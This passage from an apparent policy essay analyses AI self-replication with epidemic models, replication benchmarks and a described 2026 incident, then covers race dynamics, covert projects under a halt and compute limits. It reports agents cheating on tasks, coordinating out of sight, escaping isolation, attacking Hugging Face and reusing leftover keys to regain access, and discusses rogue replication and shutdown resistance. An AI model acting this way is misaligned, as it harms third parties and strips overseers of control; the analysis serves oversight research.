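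| One copy an hour, removed after 10 days | 240 | 0.4% |

For AI, a machine is protected if a copy can't start on it, or if defenders reliably remove the copy before it makes another. Its owner may have fixed the weaknesses that would let an intruder in. A cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, may refuse customers it can't identify, or may watch for unusual activity and shut it down. A cheap laptop can't run a large model, but counting it as protected would overstate protection, because a system that recognises unsuitable machines will skip them. The relevant figure is the protected share of the machines that could run the model and that the system would try.

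A defence that sometimes fails has to be installed on more machines. If it stops 90% of attempts and R₀ is 5, defenders have to install it on 89% of machines, compared with 80% for a perfect defence. If R₀ is 20, even installing it on every machine isn't enough, because the 10% of attempts that succeed still give an R of 2.

The formula also assumes that copies try machines at random. An AI system could instead choose badly defended machines. These are often on the same neglected network, where R can exceed one even if the worldwide share looks safe. Protection can also lapse. A machine with every known fix is exposed again as soon as a person or an AI system discovers a new flaw, whereas vaccinated people keep much of their immunity for years.

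### Smallpox and the Slammer worm

In 1967 smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. Health workers ended it by searching for cases and vaccinating the people around each one, as well as by mass vaccination. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

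If smallpox eradication had stopped at 99%, every country would have had to keep vaccinating forever. Yugoslavia had been free of smallpox for about four decades when a pilgrim brought it back from Iraq in 1972. The disease infected 175 people and killed 35, and the authorities vaccinated about 18 million to stop it. Countries could safely stop vaccinating only once the virus was no longer circulating anywhere. Eliminating the last few cases therefore matters more than the number of people they infect would suggest.

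Laboratory stocks are the exception. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. Similarly, a copy of an AI system on a disconnected hard disk doesn't spread, and internet searches won't find it, but someone can start it again years later.

Smallpox spread slowly enough for people to contain it. About two weeks usually passed between one case and the next, the rash was easy to recognise, and vaccination within a few days of exposure could still prevent the disease. The Slammer worm, a self-copying program that attacked a flaw in Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, spread too fast for people to contain it in this way. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines, and the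 total reached at least 75,000.

Nobody could have removed copies of Slammer fast enough to bring R below one. Only protection already in place made a difference, and many owners hadn't installed the fix Microsoft had published six months earlier. Restarting a machine erased the worm, but an unpatched machine could catch it again within minutes. Slammer flooded networks, put cash machines out of service and delayed flights, but it destroyed no data, so the world could tolerate a complete failure to stop it once it had started spreading.

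Slammer was 376 bytes long. An AI model of about 119 gigabytes is over 300 million times larger and takes far longer to send and start, so it would spread at a speed between those of the two cases. How close it comes to Slammer's speed depends on what AI systems can do.

### What self-replication tests have found

Researchers can't measure R directly without releasing an AI system onto the internet, so they test whether a system can carry out the steps needed to copy itself when told to. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 systems built on openly available models. Each system had access to a second machine and ten attempts, and an attempt counted as successful only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Eleven of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with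 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

Those systems didn't have to break into the second machine or pay for it. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers more of the process, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

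RepliBench scores each step separately, but a system would have to complete all of them to escape. A system that completed each of four steps 60% of the time would complete all four 13% of the time if the steps were independent. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The institute considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

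*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US non-profit Palisade Research, then tested a whole sequence. The researchers told AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

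| Model | Runs | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models copied the larger Qwen model because they had no access to their own parameters, so only the Qwen results are strictly self-replication. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in every run but got a copy working in only two. Most of the improvement over nine months was therefore in installing the copy, the step that had limited models in RepliBench.

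Copies could also make further copies. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and then to India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or under an hour each on average, with no human help after the first instruction. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite.

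Multiplying those numbers gives an R₀ of about 240, and a tolerable unprotected share of 0.4%. Even if only 6% of hourly attempts succeeded, R₀ would be about 14. Using the median may also underestimate R, because R depends on the average time to removal, and a few intrusions that go unnoticed for months raise the average.

But these figures are for conditions where easy targets are plentiful. Each server in the experiment had one simple flaw, no defensive software and the right hardware, and the agent's instructions included its address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spread outside the experiment is probably finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable chips. If a copy takes more than 10 days on average to find one, and removal also averages 10 days, R is below one however fast installation is.

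Later models are better at breaking into computer systems. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and risks, reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity evaluations. In the same document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

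Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases. Whatever the companies' reasons, the tests don't support the belief that self-replication is still far off.

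### From rogue replication to rogue deployment

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a threat model called "rogue replication", about AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown with nobody controlling them. At the time, no published experiment had shown a model breaking into another machine and installing a working copy of itself there. The Palisade study later demonstrated this on simple targets, using models that anyone can download.

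80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's later work on rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs without permission on the computers of the company that built it. By its account, training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, and on METR's hardest tasks the agents routinely tried to cheat. A model that could use more computing power to finish a task, or to appear to have finished it, has a reason to take some, even without a drive to survive.

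An AI system copying itself within a company's own data centre would avoid most of the obstacles in the Palisade experiment, because the chips, the model's files and the network connections are already there. Defenders would also have an advantage they lack on the internet, because one organisation owns every machine and can switch them all off if it notices the copying in time.

### Twelve hundred agents in five days

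OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows how long it can take to notice a problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, in the incident that led to California's lawsuit, were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and some looked for ways to cheat.

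On the evening of 8 July, one agent started using a shared software store as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted 53 agents posting messages there after three hours and 76 after six. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack took off, over 90% joined it.

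Participation in a shared project spread among the agents like an epidemic, but the agents did not copy themselves. OpenAI had started every one of them, so it controlled how many there could be, and stopping the tests would have ended the growth. The incident is weak evidence about b, the rate at which AI systems can make copies, and much better evidence about D, the time that removal takes.

OpenAI's technical report describes several missed chances. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced the activity to agents that were using the software store to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, closed the hole the agents had used, and installed a fresh copy. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to leave messages, and they soon used another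 unknown flaw to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

The attack lost momentum before OpenAI intervened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why but suspects that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI says it received its next important alert on 19 July and stopped the tests on 20 July, more than 11 days after the main message board began. If each agent had copied itself once every 10 days, that delay would have put R slightly above one.

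Removal was hard to complete even on OpenAI's own machines. On 19 July, agents running a different model found digital keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. As with Slammer, the machines remained open to new intruders because the cleanup had not closed every route back in. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too.

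The tests ran with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could see the models' full abilities. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, removal would probably be faster for a released model. But developers test their most capable models before release, often with fewer safeguards, so removal may take longest for the systems most able to spread.

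### What slows the spread

A worm like Slammer could run on an ordinary server, but a capable AI model needs specialised chips with a lot of memory, which few machines on the internet have. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade study ran on two H100 chips and the smaller one on a single older chip. The most capable models may need much more hardware, and a system trying to spread beyond its developer's network would first have to get its own files out. It might avoid both problems by installing a smaller model instead, but the copies would be less capable.

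Renting a chip to run the smaller Qwen model costs $1 to $2 an hour, so running a thousand copies for a year would cost roughly $9 million to $18 million. An AI system that can't earn or steal that much can't reach that scale by renting, however good it is at installing itself. Breaking into machines avoids the rent, but the owner may notice that someone else is using their expensive chips.

Cloud companies can lower both parts of R. Checking who their customers are and how they pay slows copying, and closing suspicious accounts shortens each copy's life. Identity checks alone may not work for long, since obtaining money and compute were the steps that models handled best in simplified RepliBench tasks. Monitoring what customers run is harder to evade, but it helps only where companies do it, and renters would move to those that don't.

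Automated defence matters most when copying is fast. If each copy makes another every hour, defenders have to remove each copy in less than an hour on average, which rules out waiting for a human analyst. An AI that is copying itself leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and unexpected use of chips. But Air and colleagues point out that ordinary AI businesses produce the same traces, and that the agents in their experiment didn't all transfer or install the model in the same way.

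Even a very good automated system can leave R above one. Suppose it removes 99% of copies within 6 minutes and people remove the remaining 1% after 10 days. The average time to removal is then

0.99 × 0.1 hours + 0.01 × 240 hours ≈ 2.5 hours.

At one copy an hour, R is 2.5, almost entirely because of the 1% of copies that monitoring misses. To bring R below one, monitoring would have to miss fewer than about one copy in 270. If suitable machines are scarce and each copy finds a new one only once a day, R falls to about 0.1 with the same defence. The effects of scarce hardware and fast removal multiply, so a regime can tolerate much less perfect monitoring if it also keeps capable chips hard to access.

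### When people do the copying

Open-weight models don't need to replicate themselves to spread, because people copy them to use them. The reproduction number is of little help here, because D, the time a copy lasts, has no limit. A copy on a private disk stays there until its owner deletes it, and no authority knows where all the copies are.

Suppose 10,000 people download a model before a government bans it, and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it. On average, ten copies will remain, and the chance that none remains is about 1 in 22,000. Each remaining copy works as well as the original and can be copied for everyone else. Hosting platforms can take the file down, which makes it harder to find, but they can't delete it from the computers of people who already downloaded it. OpenAI, by contrast, could restrict access to the model behind the Hugging Face attack because the known copies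 were on machines it controlled.

Publishing a model's weights also makes self-replication easier. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this. Safety training offers little protection because, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, users can remove it from an open-weight model quickly and cheaply.

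The same institute lists benefits of open models, including wider scrutiny and more room for experiment. Most published models do little harm, so the fact that nobody can recall a model isn't enough to justify forbidding its publication. The case for zero tolerance applies to models whose misuse could be catastrophic. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that existential risks call for prevention instead of reaction. For open-weight models, that means testing before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies.

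A ban on publishing one model would still not keep its abilities scarce indefinitely. When the institute wrote its report, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The report describes the time before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available as a buffer in which defenders can prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Once a model is published, hardware is the main limit on who can run it. Fairly few people can run a model that needs hundreds of chips, even if anyone can download it. The smaller Qwen model, which made three copies of itself in under three hours, already fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

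## When a violator's head start cannot be undone

When Russia deployed a banned missile, the United States could leave the treaty and build its own missiles. If a developer builds superintelligence in breach of a ban, nobody might be able to respond. The developer could become too powerful to punish, or it could lose control of its system, in which case punishing it would achieve nothing. Precautions that work against one of these dangers may not work against the other.

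### Domination and loss of control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could be an AI system or the people who control it.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the online essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. It cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and aircraft, but it had also spent years manufacturing them. A hidden AI project would start with little more than software, and would have to turn its lead into money, weapons or control of other people's computers before it could dominate anyone.

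A violator that gains an advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States did not try to conquer the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. But Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises Bostrom's view that many of the restraints on people would not apply to an artificial system. For example, most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because losing everything would hurt more than doubling it would help. An AI system that valued every extra unit of resources equally would take the bet if the odds were slightly better than even.

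A violator that never sought to dominate the world could still lose control of its AI system. A company might train a forbidden system just to sell a better product, then find that the system pursues goals nobody intended and resists being shut down. Such a system could do irreparable harm without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. For example, it could kill most of humanity and be destroyed in the process, a catastrophe as permanent as one actor dominating the world.

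A developer can dominate others only if it is well ahead of them, so a violator that arrives second may be tolerable. But a violator can lose control of its system however late it arrives, and arriving late makes this less dangerous only if earlier developers have built systems or defences that can contain an escaped system.

### Why developers cut corners in a race

The prize for being first also affects how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely.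 The enmity e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

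s = μ/(en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The table gives the results for μ = 1, along with those for a version in which every team knows every team's capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

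More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. A higher μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than haste. Surprisingly, public knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race becomes very dangerous.

This could be a problem for inspectors, whose reports might show rivals how close they are. But according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, teams may instead discover they are far apart and compete less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. AI that speeds up AI research could make a small lead matter this much, because the lead would grow.

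*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. Each can deploy the technology now or learn to make it safer first, and a disaster would hurt both. If the states are only moderately hostile to each other, or the gap between them is large, the state that is behind doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the state that is behind deploys a risky version because it has no other way to win. The state most likely to cheat in this model is therefore a hostile one that is slightly behind.

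Safety research can even increase the risk of disaster in the model. For example, a state might choose a weak version of a technology with a 1% risk of disaster over a strong version with a 20% risk. If researchers then cut the strong version's risk to 8%, the state may switch to it, raising the risk from 1% to 8%. Everyone would be safer than before only if further research cut the strong version's risk to below 1%.

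*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). It predicts that if the prize for being first is large, developers will deploy early however bad the possible disaster. A developer who expects its rival to deploy anyway can't avoid the disaster by holding back, and would only give up the prize.

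That conclusion depends on what each developer expects the others to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, reassurance from inspections that others aren't racing could remove much of the motive to race, but it wouldn't deter a developer who is more eager to win when nobody else is competing.

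### Halted rivals and moving rivals

A ban on dangerous AI development stops most of the competition, so developers have less reason to rush. But it also means that a cheat no longer has to outrun anyone. Let D be the distance to a forbidden capability, measured in months of progress at the normal pace, and let v be a covert project's speed as a fraction of that pace. If the speed stays constant, the project arrives after

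D/v months.

A project that is 12 months from the capability at normal speed needs 10 years at a tenth of that speed. If AI makes its research ten times as fast, the project needs one year.

| Covert project's speed | Arrival if everyone else halts | Arrival if others continue at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | After 10 years | 9 years after the others |
| 0.32 | After about 3 years | About 2 years after the others |
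| 1 | After 1 year | At the same time as the others |

A project that stays slower than its rivals never catches them, so it is harmless as a competitor while they keep working. If law-abiding developers could also use AI to work ten times as fast, they would reach the capability in about five weeks, while the covert project would still need a year. Under a halt, however, the same project could eventually have the world's only superintelligence.

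Inspectors are much more likely to discover the project if they have more time. If they have a 2% chance of discovering it each month, it has a 78% chance of staying hidden for one year but a 9% chance of staying hidden for 10. Governments also need time to respond after a discovery, so the chance of stopping the project in time is lower than the chance of discovering it.

A halt therefore tolerates less cheating than a regime in which law-abiding developers keep advancing, but it can still be safer. If five law-abiding developers continue and each has an independent 10% chance of losing control of the system it builds, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Under a halt with one covert project, on the worst-case assumption that the project's success would certainly be a catastrophe, the risk is 9% if the project needs 10 years and 78% if it needs only one. The case for a halt thus depends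 heavily on keeping covert projects slow, as well as on how safe the law-abiding developers would be.

Law-abiding developers who keep advancing also create better models for others to steal. A thief who copies their best model catches up with them immediately, however slow the thief's own research is. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Under a halt, a thief can take only what existed when the halt began.

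### How much faster AI makes research

Ten times as much research labour speeds up progress less than tenfold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. Progress in algorithms then rises with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour makes it about 3.2 times as fast. If the same rule applied to a covert project that started at a tenth of normal speed, ten times the labour would raise it to about 0.32 of normal speed, and a year's worth of normal progress would take it a little over three years. It would need a hundred times the labour to reach normal speed. A hidden project would also have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas.

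The speed might not stay constant, however. A project that starts at a tenth of normal speed and doubles its speed every year would cover the 12 months of normal progress in about three years instead of ten.

The best recent evidence on research speed comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's tentative estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate.

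Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress today probably takes about ten times the research labour, partly because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times in their own work. Both figures are uncertain, but they are consistent with each other. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

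The doubling makes delaying a planned halt more harmful. At twice the normal pace, developers make 12 months of normal progress in six months. If governments began the halt three months late, developers would already have made half of that progress, and the covert project in the example would need five years instead of ten to make the rest. It would also start with better AI researchers, because companies would have improved their models in the meantime.

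METR also measures what models can do by themselves. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

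Lifland and colleagues, who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

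These forecasts rely heavily on METR's study of Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm it. Less than three months earlier, the group had used its most aggressive model to estimate a less than 4% chance of the acceleration it now infers. That error is a reason to distrust exact dates, but it also means the group had been underestimating the speed of progress.

Models do much worse on work that is harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to investigate still requires good human researchers, a covert project has to recruit them and keep them quiet.

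*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark put AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would make up a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so AI's performance in real work may be falling further behind the benchmarks.

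### Running a supervised project for comparison

Inspectors would find it hard to estimate a covert project's speed during a long halt, because nobody would be doing the same research in the open. One proposal is for international authorities to run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as they think a covert one could have. If the supervised project took 20 months to make the progress normally made in two, they would estimate v, the covert project's speed relative to normal, at 0.1. They could then work out how long a hidden project would need and how often to inspect.

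The comparison could easily make them too confident. If five covert teams were each as capable as the supervised one, and chance decided which was fastest, at least one covert team would be ahead of it five times out of six. The supervised team might also miss an idea that someone else finds, and its own discoveries could leak to the projects it was supposed to imitate.

The larger objection is that the project would move towards the capability that the halt is meant to prevent. Losing control of a superintelligence could be irreversible, which weakens the comparison supporters can make to penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network and survives if the test fails. If the authorities could supervise such research safely, other developers could ask to work under the same supervision, and the halt would be harder to justify.

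A safer version would give the team a few chips and ask it to reproduce a known, permitted system. Without advancing the frontier, this would measure how much computing power a small team can save through better algorithms. It would be a weaker guide to how hard an unknown capability is to reach, so inspectors should still allow a wide margin.

### When society has time to prepare

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. An AI system may find a promising drug quickly, but testing it on patients still takes years. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly compares AI to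 electricity and the internet.

If they are right, a violator needs time to use a capability as well as time to build it. Breakout time is then

D/v + the time needed to turn the capability into a lasting advantage.

If the covert project builds its system in one year but needs another four to gain an advantage from it, inspectors have up to five years to find it, minus the time governments need to respond. If inspectors have a 2% chance of finding the project each month, it has a 30% chance of staying hidden for five years, compared with 78% for one year.

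This argument applies best to a developer who needs factories, customers or soldiers. It applies less well to attackers, who don't wait for regulators or for organisations to adopt their products. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of gaining access to the internet, and no company had to change how it worked first. The argument is also weaker for loss of control if the system can do its damage through computers that are already connected.

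Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to doing open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected AI agents' papers, though the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a hospital is more resilient if it can keep treating patients when its computers fail, no matter who attacked it.

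Leading developers could provide some of the time this takes. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in a 2023 paper that better algorithms let small developers reach old capabilities at lower cost, but also let large developers get more from the compute they have. The largest developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and can warn others and help prepare defences. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would match the leader's earlier result after about four years.

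Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a new capability becomes widely available. Open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. That lag may be long enough to repair widely used software, but not to replace ageing equipment in thousands of hospitals. If AI research speeds up and repairs don't, society will have to absorb more new capabilities in the same number of months.

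A halt removes this early warning. With no law-abiding developers ahead, governments might first learn of a dangerous capability when a violator uses it. But a buffer protects people only from those who gain the capability later. It doesn't help if the leading developer seizes power or loses control of its system, and some attacks may have no good defence however early the warning comes.

The disagreement depends partly on facts researchers can measure. Kapoor and colleagues' case would be stronger if expert reviewers kept rejecting AI-written research, new capabilities took years to change what companies and armies can do, and defenders regularly finished their repairs before open-weight models caught up. Governments could then leave some small violators to reactive suppression. Lifland and colleagues' case would be stronger if other companies saw the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic,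 and if it continued on work that nobody can check automatically. Reliable evidence that developers can control their most capable systems would weaken the case for a halt, because letting law-abiding developers stay ahead would then be much safer.

For a regime that chooses a halt, the most important unknown is how much AI researchers can achieve with few chips. If progress still requires huge experiments, a small hidden project might be slow enough for inspectors to find it before it finishes. If researchers can work out most improvements without such experiments, even a small project could finish within a year or two.

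## How much unmonitored computing power a regime can live with

Governments that want to halt dangerous AI development need to regulate something they can count, such as chips. People can copy data and software in minutes, and researchers take their ideas with them when they change jobs. Chips are easier to control because somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool every one, and training the largest systems takes thousands of them.

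Few companies can make these chips. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft agreement, report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI chips. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for high-speed memory. China is developing its own supply chain, but for now inspectors could cover most of the world's production by watching a few factories.

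Compute is only a proxy for danger, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer it to testing because regulators can measure it before a dangerous system exists. Regulators can test a model only after somebody has trained it, and no test covers failures that nobody has thought of.

### Where four proposals draw the line

Proposals for an international agreement limit the number of operations in a training run, counted in FLOP. Some also limit the processing speed of the hardware, which the table gives in H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the figures from eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. These four are MIRI's agreement, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Appendix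 B of *Keep the Future Human* describes how a government could put Aguirre's limits into effect.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training needs approval or a licence above | Hardware needs monitoring or a licence above | Hardware banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | No limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit | No limit | No limit |
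| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling. MIRI's agreement also limits additional training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published many of them, so a ban on only new models would let people keep improving the old ones.

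The highest ban in the table is a thousand times the lowest, and none of the figures marks a point at which AI is known to become catastrophic. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times MIRI's proposed limit, and it has not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level at which they expect danger because nobody knows where that level is, and because they wanted to leave room for better algorithms. Existing laws also set compute thresholds, but they allow developers to train models above them. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers those above 10^26.

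A regime can tolerate some violations if its legal limit is well below the computation needed to build a dangerous system. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a dangerous system takes 10^27. A hidden project that has just passed the limit has done only a thousandth of the necessary computation, so inspectors still have time to find it. They would have almost no time if a dangerous system took 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

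### Checking the chips that inspectors know about

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

Monitored chips are the easiest to control, because if inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut and check that it stays off. But cutting the power also stops harmless work, such as running existing models. MIRI's agreement would allow this work, so inspectors need a way to tell it apart from forbidden training.

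In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs without watching every chip. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and its owner would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random and ask the owner to prove which run had produced the snapshots. If a forbidden run used a tenth of the chips, inspectors who checked 44 chips would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of those. Later proposals kept parts of this scheme. MIRI's *Summary* of a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, for instance, suggests that data centres log what their chips do and that inspectors re-run some of that work on hardware both sides trust.

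Since any one check can fail, researchers recommend using several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes six layers of verification, using methods such as cameras that reveal tampering, inspections of suspected sites, records from companies that supply data centres, and satellite images, including infrared ones. Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford published a similar list the same year. That list also includes inspections of chip factories, monitoring of electricity use and advance approval of training runs, according to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

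Layers of monitoring help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each have a 60% chance of catching a violation, all three miss it about 6% of the time. But if one violator in ten has a government's protection, which defeats all three checks, the chance of a miss rises to about 16%, and adding more checks of the same kind can't bring it below 10%. In that case, a layer that doesn't depend on the host government, such as satellite images or a whistleblower who has left the country, helps more than another camera that the government can block.

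### New chips, smuggled chips and rented chips

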